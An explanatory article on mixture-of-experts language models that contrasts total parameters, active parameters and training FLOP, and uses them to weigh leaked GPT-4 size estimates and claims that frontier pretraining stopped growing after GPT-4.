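# Mixture-of-experts models and the measurement of pretraining scale since GPT-4

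## What do total parameters, active parameters and training FLOP each measure?

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the leading language models grew by one measure and shrank by another. Both measures can be correct because many of these models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which store far more parameters than they use on any one piece of text. Whether the largest training runs kept growing therefore depends on the measure.

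A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are short chunks of text (a word, or part of one), and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers transforms each list by multiplying it with large tables of numbers. The entries in those tables are the model's parameters, or weights, and training sets their values. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from the other tokens in the passage, and a feed-forward layer processes each token on its own. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token over a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each batch to improve its predictions. The loss measures how bad the predictions are, and is low when the model gave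 a high probability to the token that came next.

A dense model uses all its weights on every token. An MoE model does not.

### Inside an MoE layer

An MoE layer takes the place of an ordinary feed-forward layer. It holds many alternative feed-forward networks, the experts, plus a small router that chooses among them. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, set out the arithmetic. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers, *x*, by its own weights and so produces one score *h* for each expert. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

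p_i = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j)

The layer picks the few experts with the largest shares, runs the token through those and no others, and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its share:

y = Σ p_i · E_i(x), summed over the chosen experts only

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and the router's scores for a token are 2, 1, 0.1 and −1. These scores convert to shares of 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. The layer runs the two experts with the highest shares, and its output is 0.64 times the first expert's result plus 0.23 times the second's. The other two experts take up memory but do no arithmetic on this token, though the next token may well go to them. Multiplying by the shares also lets training adjust the router, which would not be possible with only a yes-or-no choice of experts.

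Nothing in these two formulas makes the router spread tokens evenly. Developers usually place different experts on different chips, so if most of a batch goes to one expert, the other chips sit idle while that expert's chip catches up. Fedus and colleagues gave each expert a fixed number of slots, equal to the tokens in the batch divided by the number of experts, times a safety margin. With 6,400 tokens, 64 experts and a margin of 1.25, each expert gets 125 slots. A token that arrives at a full expert skips the layer unchanged, which typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens in their runs. A bigger margin drops fewer tokens but leaves more slots empty, and empty slots still use compute time and memory. The team also added a small penalty to the loss that is lowest when the router spreads tokens evenly.

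### Total and active parameters

Total parameters are all the weights a model stores, including every expert. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines active parameters as the weights of the experts chosen for a token plus those of the parts of the network that every token passes through, such as attention. In a dense model the two numbers are the same.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, write both counts as formulas for a simple family of models that use one expert per token. If *d* is the length of the list of numbers for each token, *L* the number of layers, *V* the number of distinct tokens and *E* the number of experts per layer, then

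total = 2dV + (4 + 9E) · L · d²

active = 2dV + 13 · L · d²

The term 2*dV* counts the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Attention contributes the 4 and each expert contributes 9. The number of experts per layer, *E*, appears only in the formula for total parameters, so adding experts does not change the active count. One model in the paper has *d* = 1,024, 16 layers, 50,257 distinct tokens and 32 experts per layer, which comes to 5.0 billion total parameters and 321 million active ones. Embeddings make up almost a third of those 321 million, so at small scale it also matters whether an author includes them in the count, and not all do.

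The active share, which is active parameters divided by total parameters, differs from the share of experts in use. Google's GLaM uses two of the 64 experts in each MoE layer per token, or 3.1%, but Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *GLaM* that 96.6 billion of its 1.2 trillion parameters are active, or 8%. The active share is higher because attention and the ordinary feed-forward networks, which GLaM has in every other layer, process every token. Papers often use "sparsity" to mean the fraction of experts that stay idle, so a reader has to convert that figure before comparing models by active share.

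The total parameter count determines how much memory the weights occupy, and it has some bearing on quality. Du and colleagues raised the number of experts per layer in a small model from 1 to 256. Total parameters grew from 1.7 billion to 105 billion, while active parameters rose only from 1.70 billion to 1.89 billion. Average scores generally improved, but by far less than they would have with a dense model 60 times larger. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an Ant Group study that trained more than 300 models, concludes that neither the total nor the active count alone is a reliable guide to how well an MoE model performs.

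### From active parameters to training FLOP

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer carries out. Training FLOP is the number of these operations in a training run. It measures the amount of computation, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second.

The usual estimate follows from what happens to a single weight when the model processes a single token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the weight multiplies one number and the product joins a running sum: two operations. The backward pass then works out how to change the weights. It goes through each table of weights twice, once to carry the error signal back to the layer before and once to compute the correction to the weights themselves, and at two operations each time that makes four. Idle experts do no work in either direction. Hence

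training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Generating or reading text with the finished model needs only the forward pass, so it costs about 2 × active parameters per token.

The formula closely matches the reported figure for GPT-3, OpenAI's dense model of 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, often written 3.15e23. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, lists 3.14e23, a figure that OpenAI supplied.

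Suppose a dense model has 100 billion parameters and an MoE model has 800 billion total parameters, of which 100 billion are active. If each trains on 10 trillion tokens, both use 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6e24 training FLOP, even though the MoE model has eight times as many total parameters. Tripling the number of training tokens for either model would triple its training FLOP without changing its parameter count.

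The formula 6 × active parameters × tokens approximates training FLOP and omits the work attention does across a passage. Abnar and colleagues compared it with a more detailed count that includes this work but leaves out the router, whose arithmetic they treat as negligible. The ratio of the two counts stayed close to one at every level of sparsity and came closer as models grew. But they tested this on passages of 2,048 tokens, and the attention term grows with passage length. For a model with *d* = 8,192 and one full-sized expert active, their detailed count puts that term at about 3% of the work per layer at 2,048 tokens. Extending the same expression to 131,072 tokens makes the term twice as large as the rest of the layer's work combined. Pretraining largely on very long passages with ordinary attention would therefore take far more FLOP than the formula gives.

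The formula also leaves out the time spent moving tokens between chips to reach their experts and fetching weights from memory, since neither counts as a floating-point operation. Abnar and colleagues warn that this time could grow as models become sparser, and Ludziejewski and colleagues warn that FLOP may not reflect how long two different architectures take to train. The formula covers only one run, so it excludes failed attempts, experiments and later stages of training. Papers also define compute differently. Tian and colleagues multiply the operations of the forward pass by the number of tokens, so a budget in their paper corresponds to a figure about three times larger under the formula above.

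### Compute-optimal training and overtraining

Training FLOP depends on the product of model size and the amount of training text, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. A model that is too large uses up the budget before it has processed enough text to set its weights properly, while one that is too small cannot make use of all the text. Abnar and colleagues found that, at every level of sparsity they tried, the loss of MoE models trained on a fixed budget first falls and then rises as model size increases. The model with the lowest loss is compute-optimal.

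Tian and colleagues find that the optimal model size and the optimal number of tokens both grow roughly as the square root of the budget. With a hundred times the compute, then, a developer should train a model about ten times larger on about ten times as much text. The rule holds approximately for dense and MoE models alike, but the optimum is in a different place for each. For a budget of 1e22 FLOP, Ludziejewski and colleagues predict the following:

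| | Dense model | MoE model, 32 experts per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 18.8 billion | 12.2 billion |
| Total parameters | 18.8 billion | about 265 billion |
| Training tokens | 89 billion | 137 billion |
| Training FLOP | 1e22 | 1e22 |

The MoE model's total follows from their parameter formula. Two developers who spent the same budget, each optimally for the chosen design, would train models that differ fourteenfold in total parameters, and the model with the larger total would have a third fewer active parameters. These are predictions from fitted curves, and 1e22 FLOP is nearly twenty times the budget of the largest run used to fit them, so the direction is more reliable than the exact values. Abnar and colleagues found the same pattern in their own models, where the best total count rises and the best active count falls as sparsity increases.

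Developers often overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal, because they also have to pay to run the model afterwards. In the example above, a developer could halve the dense model to 50 billion parameters and double its training text to 20 trillion tokens. Training would still take 6e24 FLOP, but serving each token would take half as much arithmetic. The developer gives up some quality, because the loss is higher than the same training FLOP could have achieved at the compute-optimal point. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the model is used. Training takes six operations per active parameter per token and serving takes two, so serving has used as many FLOP as pretraining once the model has served three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A product with many users can reach that point early.

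Abnar and colleagues say that many published language models are overtrained for this reason. So a fall in active parameters from one generation of models to the next is weak evidence that training FLOP also fell, because developers may have used as much FLOP as before, or more, to train a model they wanted to be cheap to run.

### Trillion-parameter models before GPT-4

Parameter counts had already misled people by 2021, when Google researchers described models with more than a trillion parameters. The figures below for GPT-3, GShard (a Google translation model) and Switch Transformer come from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, except for the active parameter counts of GShard and Switch Transformer. Those counts and the figures for GLaM come from Du and colleagues, except for GLaM's training FLOP, which was calculated with the formula.

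| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training FLOP | Training energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (dense) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.1e23 | 1,287 MWh |
| GShard | 619 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.3e22 | 24 MWh |
| Switch Transformer | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 billion | 8.2e22 | 179 MWh |
| GLaM | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 3.5e23 | 456 MWh |

Switch Transformer had almost nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took about a quarter of the FLOP and a seventh of the energy to train. It used about 1.5 billion weights on each token, as many as the whole of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Fedus and colleagues aimed to raise the parameter count while holding the arithmetic per example constant. Their comparisons show that total parameters were a poor guide to arithmetic or performance. The trillion-parameter version, Switch-C, had 143 times as many parameters as T5-XXL, Google's dense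 11-billion-parameter model, but did a seventh of its arithmetic per passage. Switch-XXL had only 395 billion parameters but did as much arithmetic per passage as T5-XXL. After the same number of training steps, Switch-XXL had a lower loss than Switch-C (1.008 against 1.043) and scored higher on a reading-comprehension test. In this comparison, more arithmetic per token seems to have helped more than four times the parameters.

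Patterson and colleagues calculated the 8.2e22 in the table by multiplying the measured speed of the chips by the number of chips and the length of the run, rather than by using the formula. To reach the same total with 1.5 billion active parameters, the formula would need about 9 trillion training tokens, some nine times as many as T5-XXL had. Empty expert slots may explain part of the gap, though the published figures do not break it down. Hardware and formula estimates can evidently differ widely for a very sparse model, so it helps to know which method produced a figure.

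GLaM had more than 60 times Switch Transformer's active parameters but a slightly smaller total. It was trained on 600 billion tokens and beat GPT-3 on average across 29 language tasks, scoring 62.7 against 56.9 when given no worked examples. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, note that GLaM had seven times GPT-3's parameters and used 2.8 times less energy, and they credit its size and sparsity for the gains in both quality and efficiency. Size and sparsity can explain only part of the energy saving, because by the formula the full GLaM run took slightly more FLOP than GPT-3's. The whole saving on that run must therefore have come from doing more operations per unit of electricity, and Du and colleagues do credit newer chips and better software alongside the MoE design.

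The GLaM paper also reports that the model already matched or slightly exceeded GPT-3's scores earlier in the same run, at 280 billion tokens. The formula gives 1.6e23 FLOP up to that point, about half of GPT-3's total, while the energy used was 213 MWh, about a sixth of GPT-3's. Of that sixfold reduction in energy, roughly a factor of two came from doing less arithmetic and a factor of three from using less energy per operation. Even the factor of two doesn't cleanly measure what sparsity saves, because GLaM also trained on different and more carefully filtered text.

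## How large was GPT-4, and how sure are the figures?

OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's training FLOP, but it left GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware and training compute out of the model's technical report, citing competition and safety. As of 2026 the company has not published the design or confirmed anyone else's account of it. All figures for GPT-4's parameter count therefore come from outside OpenAI, and nearly all the detailed ones trace back to one leak in July 2023.

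### The leaks of June and July 2023

In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the driver-assistance company Comma.ai, said on the podcast Latent Space that GPT-4 was an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters "in each head". Those figures imply a total of 1.76 trillion. Hotz claimed to know only "some rough numbers on the weights", and the hosts warned that this part of the interview was "mostly rumor". According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning library PyTorch, responded that he "might have heard the same".

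A fuller account came on 10 July from SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources". The free part of their article puts GPT-4 above a trillion parameters and describes it as sparse. The details were for paying subscribers, but by the next day a summary was circulating on Twitter and Pastebin. One copy, *GPT-4's details are leaked*, contains these figures:

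| Quantity | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1.8 trillion, in 120 layers |
| Experts | 16, of about 111 billion parameters each; 2 used per token |
| Shared parameters (attention) | about 55 billion |
| Active parameters | about 280 billion |
| Training tokens | about 13 trillion |
| Hardware | about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days |
| Utilisation | 32% to 36% |
| Training FLOP | about 2.15e25 |
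| Cost of the run | about $63 million |

The A100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run uses for operations the model requires. The 111 billion is presumably one expert's weights summed over all 120 layers, or a little under a billion per layer. The 13 trillion tokens include repeats, because OpenAI reportedly trained on its text twice and its code four times. Repeats should be counted when estimating FLOP, since a token takes as much arithmetic on the second pass as on the first.

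The copy includes its writer's own guesses, such as that OpenAI had collected college textbooks by hand, and at least one unit is wrong. It gives 560 trillion operations per generated token, but two operations for each of 280 billion active weights make 560 billion.

### Checking the figures against each other

The parameter counts add up. Sixteen experts of 111 billion plus 55 billion shared weights make 1.83 trillion, and two experts plus the shared weights make 277 billion, which gives an active share of about 15%. Six operations per active parameter per token then give

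6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

If these figures are right, GPT-4 had ten times GPT-3's total parameters, only 1.6 times its active parameters, and about 70 times its training FLOP. Most of the increase in FLOP came from processing about 43 times as many tokens.

The hardware offers another way to estimate training FLOP:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training, so 25,000 of them can do 7.8e18 per second. That is 6.1e25 operations over 90 days, or 6.7e25 over 100 days. At 33% utilisation, they would do 2.0e25 in 90 days. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow works through both calculations as separate approaches, gets roughly 2e25 from each, and settles on 2.5e25.

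This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all the inputs (parameters, tokens, chips and days) come from the same leak. If the leak's source had been wrong about the whole design, the two calculations would still agree.

Dividing 2.18e25, the unrounded result of the parameter formula, by the chips' peak output gives a utilisation of 36% for a 90-day run and 32% for a 100-day run, which are the two ends of the leaked range. The most likely explanation is that someone calculated utilisation from the FLOP estimate instead of measuring it, in which case multiplying by it only returns the same estimate. The leaked summary attributes the low utilisation partly to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies, but that explanation could have been added after the figure was calculated.

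The leaked utilisation range is plausible, since it falls within the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, considers typical of large training runs. Training on 39 trillion tokens instead of 13 trillion would have required the chips to run at about full speed, so the hardware figures are evidence against very large errors, but much weaker evidence against small ones. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the same chips running for the same number of days would give between 1.8e25 and 3.4e25 FLOP. The chip count is also uncertain. Commentators have cited 10,000 and 20,000 A100s as well, and 10,000 could have reached about 2e25 FLOP in six months at 40% utilisation.

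### Eight experts or sixteen, and how many active?

The two leaks nearly agree on total parameters but not on the number of experts. Hotz also did not say how many of his eight experts work on each token, which is the number that matters for training FLOP. Assuming 13 trillion tokens throughout, and that Hotz's 220 billion already includes attention, the possible readings are:

| Reading | Active parameters | Training FLOP |
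|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis design, 2 of 16 experts plus shared weights | 277 billion | 2.2e25 |
| Hotz design, 1 of 8 experts | 220 billion | 1.7e25 |
| Hotz design, 2 of 8 experts | 440 billion | 3.4e25 |
| Every parameter active | 1.8 trillion | 1.4e26 |

The last row uses the total parameter count in the formula, and its result is more than six times too high if the SemiAnalysis design is right. Even at 100% utilisation, the reported 25,000 A100s would have needed about 208 days to reach 1.4e26 FLOP, twice as long as the reported run. Hotz's design with two active experts would have required 51% to 57% utilisation, which is possible but above the usual range.

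The rumours may also share a source. Hotz's eight experts of 220 billion parameters have the same total as 16 experts of 110 billion, and the two experts that each token uses in the SemiAnalysis design have 222 billion between them. Hotz's version also includes the number 16, as the number of "inferences" GPT-4 supposedly makes for each answer. He may well have heard a garbled version of what SemiAnalysis later published. If the information came from the same people, the July leak does little to confirm the earlier claims, although The Decoder treated it as confirming most of what people like Hotz had already shared. The news site Semafor reported a different total, 1 trillion parameters.

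Patel and Wong also argue that GPT-4 is sparse from the speed and price of the service, which were public. To generate a token, a dense model has to read every one of its weights from memory. They calculate that eight H100s, the successors to Nvidia's A100s, could not read the weights of a trillion-parameter dense model fast enough to produce 33 tokens per second, their upper figure for comfortable reading. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed, on A100s by their account, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. So if GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, it almost certainly doesn't use them all for each token. But the argument assumes the trillion parameters, and a dense model of, say, 200 billion would also be fast enough.

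### Nvidia's 1.8-trillion-parameter model

In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the company's new Blackwell chips at its annual conference. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) paraphrases him as saying that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters and took several trillion tokens to train. His slide used the less specific name "GPT-MoE". Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) describes a chart with that model at the top of the scale, at 1.8 trillion parameters, and notes that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the earlier leak. Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia and once an intern at OpenAI, then referred to "GPT-4-1.8T" on X. Nvidia's product material also uses GPT-MoE-1.8T as an example workload, without linking it to OpenAI.

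Nvidia's use of the 1.8 trillion figure is the best outside support for it, because Nvidia sells OpenAI its chips and could well know how large GPT-4 is. But the figure had been public for eight months by then, and Nvidia may have adopted it as a realistic example. Nvidia's chip count is also close to the one in the summary leaked in July 2023. According to Slashdot, Nvidia claimed that training a 1.8-trillion-parameter model would have taken 8,000 chips of the H100's generation, while the leaked summary projected about 8,192 H100s for retraining GPT-4.

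Nvidia's figures also do not establish the number of active parameters. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* quotes Huang's estimate that a model with trillions of parameters, trained on trillions of tokens, would need "30 billion quadrillion" operations, or 3e25, which is close to the leaked 2.15e25. A total of 3e25 corresponds to 280 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, or equally to a dense model of 1.8 trillion parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens. The phrase "several trillion tokens" fits the dense model rather better.

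A few months later, Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024) again compared models by total parameters in a talk at the Hot Chips conference. Their chart of model sizes places GPT-MoE-1.8T after Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, as the latest step in a "70,000X" growth over a decade. If GPT-MoE is GPT-4 and the leak is accurate, it uses about 280 billion weights per token, fewer than Llama's 405 billion.

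### Epoch AI's estimate and the cost of the run

In its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1e25, an estimate it rates "low-precision" and derives from training hardware and duration. Running 25,000 A100s for 95 days at 33% utilisation gives the same figure, and the Epoch AI analysis *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) still assumes that training took 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore probably another calculation from the leaked figures, so it doesn't further confirm them.

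Epoch AI's list rates its GPT-4 figure "low-precision" but gives no error range. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has the same rating, gives some idea of the uncertainty. Epoch AI puts it at 3.4e25 with a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26, roughly a factor of three either way. For GPT-4, The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reports that Epoch AI researchers assumed between 1e25 and 1e26 in a simulation of training runs. Even the top of that range is below the 1.4e26 calculated by treating every parameter as active.

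One clue comes from another developer, the start-up Inflection, which said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4e24. But Inflection had already reported 1e25 for the weaker Inflection-2, and Epoch AI assumes that the newer model took at least as much. If that assumption and the 40% figure are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5e25 FLOP. That is close to 2.1e25 given the uncertainty, and Inflection may have relied on the same public estimates of GPT-4's compute as everyone else.

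The leaked cost is less reliable than the FLOP figure, because it depends on a price as well as on the number of chips and days. Twenty-five thousand chips running for 90 to 100 days use 54 to 60 million chip-hours. At the leaked summary's assumed price of about $1 per chip-hour, that comes to $54 million to $60 million, slightly less than the $63 million it gives. The $63 million covers renting the chips for this one run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates half a billion dollars, starting from OpenAI's spending, including leaked figures of more than $400 million on compute and data in 2022.

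These sums can all be right, since a company's spending over a year pays for much more than one training run. But that also makes spending a poor guide to FLOP. Converting the half-billion dollars into A100 time at $1 per hour would give about eight times the computation reported for GPT-4 in the leak.

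## Which measure does the claim of no growth after GPT-4 rest on?

From late 2024, several analysts wrote that frontier language models had stopped growing after GPT-4. Some meant total parameters, while others meant training FLOP or training cost. They also referred to different groups of models, such as all leading models or only OpenAI's releases.

### "Much smaller" models

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made the claim about size in December 2024. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) wrote that the leading models of the day were "probably an order of magnitude smaller than GPT-4". He calculated that they would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then if the earlier trend had continued. He estimated that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

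Neither company had published a parameter count, so Erdil worked backwards from price and speed. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which also ran much faster. Using a model of what it costs to run scaled-down copies of GPT-4, he estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, and warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. "An order of magnitude" describes the difference fairly well for GPT-4o but overstates it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he guessed was only about 4.5 times smaller than GPT-4.

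Erdil compared these models with GPT-4's total of 1.8 trillion parameters. He also cited Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model from Meta that outscored the original GPT-4 on a broad index of benchmarks. GPT-4 has about 26 times as many total parameters as Llama 3.3 70B but, if the leaked design is right, only four times as many active ones.

He did not say in that article that training compute had stopped growing, and most of the reasons he gave for the shrinkage would make a model smaller without reducing its training compute. Developers were overtraining models to make them cheaper to serve, and they had adopted the "Chinchilla" scaling laws of 2022, which recommend a smaller model and more text for the same training compute than earlier work did. His example was Meta's step from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, which have the same parameter count. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training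 text rose from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion, so by the formula training FLOP rose about eightfold.

Chow and Gross-Whitaker made a narrower claim about size in their 2025 essay on the tmychow newsletter: "For two years after GPT-4, every model OpenAI released was smaller." They used Epoch AI's estimates, which inferred from price and speed that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4, and applied the same method to OpenAI's o1 and o3. Their claim covers only OpenAI's releases before 27 February 2025, when the company released GPT-4.5, which it called "our largest and best model for chat yet" in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025).

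### Similar compute and flat spending

Erdil discussed compute in another Epoch AI article, written after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in early 2025. He wrote that every frontier model then available except Grok 3 had used "a compute budget similar to GPT-4 or less". He estimated that Grok 3 used around 3e26 FLOP, more than ten times as much as GPT-4.

"Similar" is meant loosely here. Erdil estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably taken about twice GPT-4's compute, and he still counted it among the models that had not scaled up. He was denying that there had been another tenfold jump like the one he saw in GPT-4, so a model could grow by half or even double without contradicting him.

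Later in 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) restated the point for state-of-the-art models only, noting that most of those from the previous two and a half years took less than three times GPT-4's training compute. It also says that compute for the most compute-intensive models was growing fivefold a year. It explains that both can be true because the largest runs did not always produce the best models, and gives Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as an example. A model can therefore disprove the claim that nobody trained anything much larger than GPT-4 without disproving the claim that the best models were not much larger.

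Erdil also wrote that spending on training had been "fairly flat" since GPT-4. Flat spending does not imply flat compute, because a dollar bought more computation each year as chips improved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which is in the same range as the $63 million in the GPT-4 leak. After adjusting for cheaper computation, Erdil estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used twice as much compute as GPT-4.

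His claim is also about the cost of a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet the company probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

### GPT-4 against Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good test of these measures because Meta published its size, amount of training text and training FLOP. Erdil listed it among the largest frontier models of late 2024, which places it in the generation that had shrunk. The GPT-4 column below uses the leaked figures.

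| | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.8 trillion | 405 billion | 4.4 times fewer |
| Active parameters | 280 billion | 405 billion | 1.45 times more |
| Training tokens | 13 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.2 times more |
| Training FLOP | 2.2e25 | 3.8e25 | 1.7 times more |
| Chips | 25,000 A100s | up to 16,384 H100s | a third fewer |

The formula reproduces Meta's published FLOP, since 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.79e25. Both FLOP figures count only active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts FLOP for open models the same way. FLOP grew about 1.7-fold, the product of 1.45-fold growth in active parameters and 1.2-fold growth in tokens.

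Total parameters fell because Meta chose a dense model, which has no idle experts to store. It chose this design over MoE to keep training stable. Meta overtrained the smaller Llama 3 models to cut serving costs, but not this one. Its scaling experiments predicted that the best size for its compute budget was 402 billion parameters, and it trained a model with 405 billion. Those experiments stopped at 1e22 FLOP, however, so the estimate extrapolates nearly four thousandfold in compute.

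Token counts from different developers are hard to compare because each developer splits text into tokens in its own way. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters of English and Llama 2's average 3.17, so the same number of Llama 3 tokens covers about a quarter more text. Comparing Llama 3's count with GPT-4's is probably fair, since Meta took 100,000 of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary from OpenAI's tokenizer, tiktoken. But token counts alone are a poor measure of a run's scale. *ÜberWeb* lists Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, as having trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly three times GPT-4's reported number, with less than a tenth of GPT-4's FLOP.

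Meta did more arithmetic with fewer chips than GPT-4's run used because the H100 is faster than the A100 and Meta kept its chips busier. Meta reports about 400 trillion useful operations per second from each H100, or 41% utilisation, when running 16,384 of them. That is 6.6e18 operations per second in total, two and a half times what 25,000 A100s would do at 33% utilisation. At that rate, 3.8e25 FLOP takes 67 days, so Meta's run would have used about 1.1 million chip-days, against 2.25 to 2.5 million for GPT-4. Meta's run, with 1.7 times the FLOP, was therefore also cheaper unless an hour on an H100 cost more than about twice as much as an hour on an A100. The 67-day estimate leaves out downtime, and Meta logged more than 400 interruptions, so the real run took longer.

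The GPT-4 figures are less certain than Meta's, and this affects some rows more than others. Every published rumour gives GPT-4 at least a trillion total parameters, so Llama 3.1 405B has fewer whichever rumour is right. It is less certain that active parameters increased. If GPT-4 used Hotz's eight-expert design with two experts active, it had slightly more active parameters than Llama, and the ratio of Llama's FLOP to GPT-4's falls to 1.1. With one expert active, the ratio rises to 2.2.

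A writer using the SemiAnalysis figures could accurately say either that the leading dense model of 2024 was less than a quarter of GPT-4's size, or that it used almost 50% more weights on each token and took 70% more computation to train. Both statements are compatible with Erdil's "similar to GPT-4", since 1.7 times the computation is within the factor of two that he allowed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

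### Exhausted returns or a postponed scale-up

People who accepted some version of the claim disagreed about why growth had stopped. Some thought that larger pretraining runs no longer brought enough improvement. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling pretraining had "plateaued", according to Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that a year later he dated the age of scaling to roughly 2020 to 2025 and expected an age of research to follow.

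Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published in December 2024, gathers much of the early evidence for this view. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its new family, for 2024 and then removed the date from its website.

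*Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024) attributed such stories to "fear, uncertainty and doubt". In a passage that Understanding AI quotes, it said that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model performed as well as its scale predicted. Anthropic then kept it private and used it to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model that was cheaper to serve. Understanding AI replied that both stories could be true. It argued that OpenAI's new $200-a-month subscription suggested customers would pay for a much better model, so a company that had one would have released it at a high price.

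This dispute is about runs that were larger than GPT-4's, or that outsiders believed to be. The later evidence is also about such runs. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a post on the GreaterWrong forum site, lists GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 as models that took about ten times the compute of their predecessors and disappointed. Anyone who argues from these models that returns ran out has to accept that some developers did scale up, because there would otherwise be no results from which to judge the returns.

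Others thought developers had only postponed the scale-up. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, as writing that pretraining "isn't dead". He expected developers to return to it once gains from reasoning slowed to "log-linear returns", meaning that each tenfold increase in compute brings roughly the same step in quality. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer, were still improving with relatively little extra compute.

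Chow and Gross-Whitaker called pretraining "resting". They fitted a curve to benchmark scores and pretraining compute for eight Llama 3 models, extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute, and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above the curve. That supports continued returns to pretraining compute, though the curve was extended to more than six times the compute of the largest Llama model, and they had only an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute.

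Erdil described a "pause" of around two years and gave practical reasons for it. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every five months, the high end of Epoch AI's estimates, waiting 17 months gives the same benefit as a tenfold increase in compute, so a developer has good reason to delay a very expensive run. Buying the chips also costs about ten times as much as the run, because a cluster lasts for years while a run takes months. A $300 million run therefore needs at least $3 billion of hardware.

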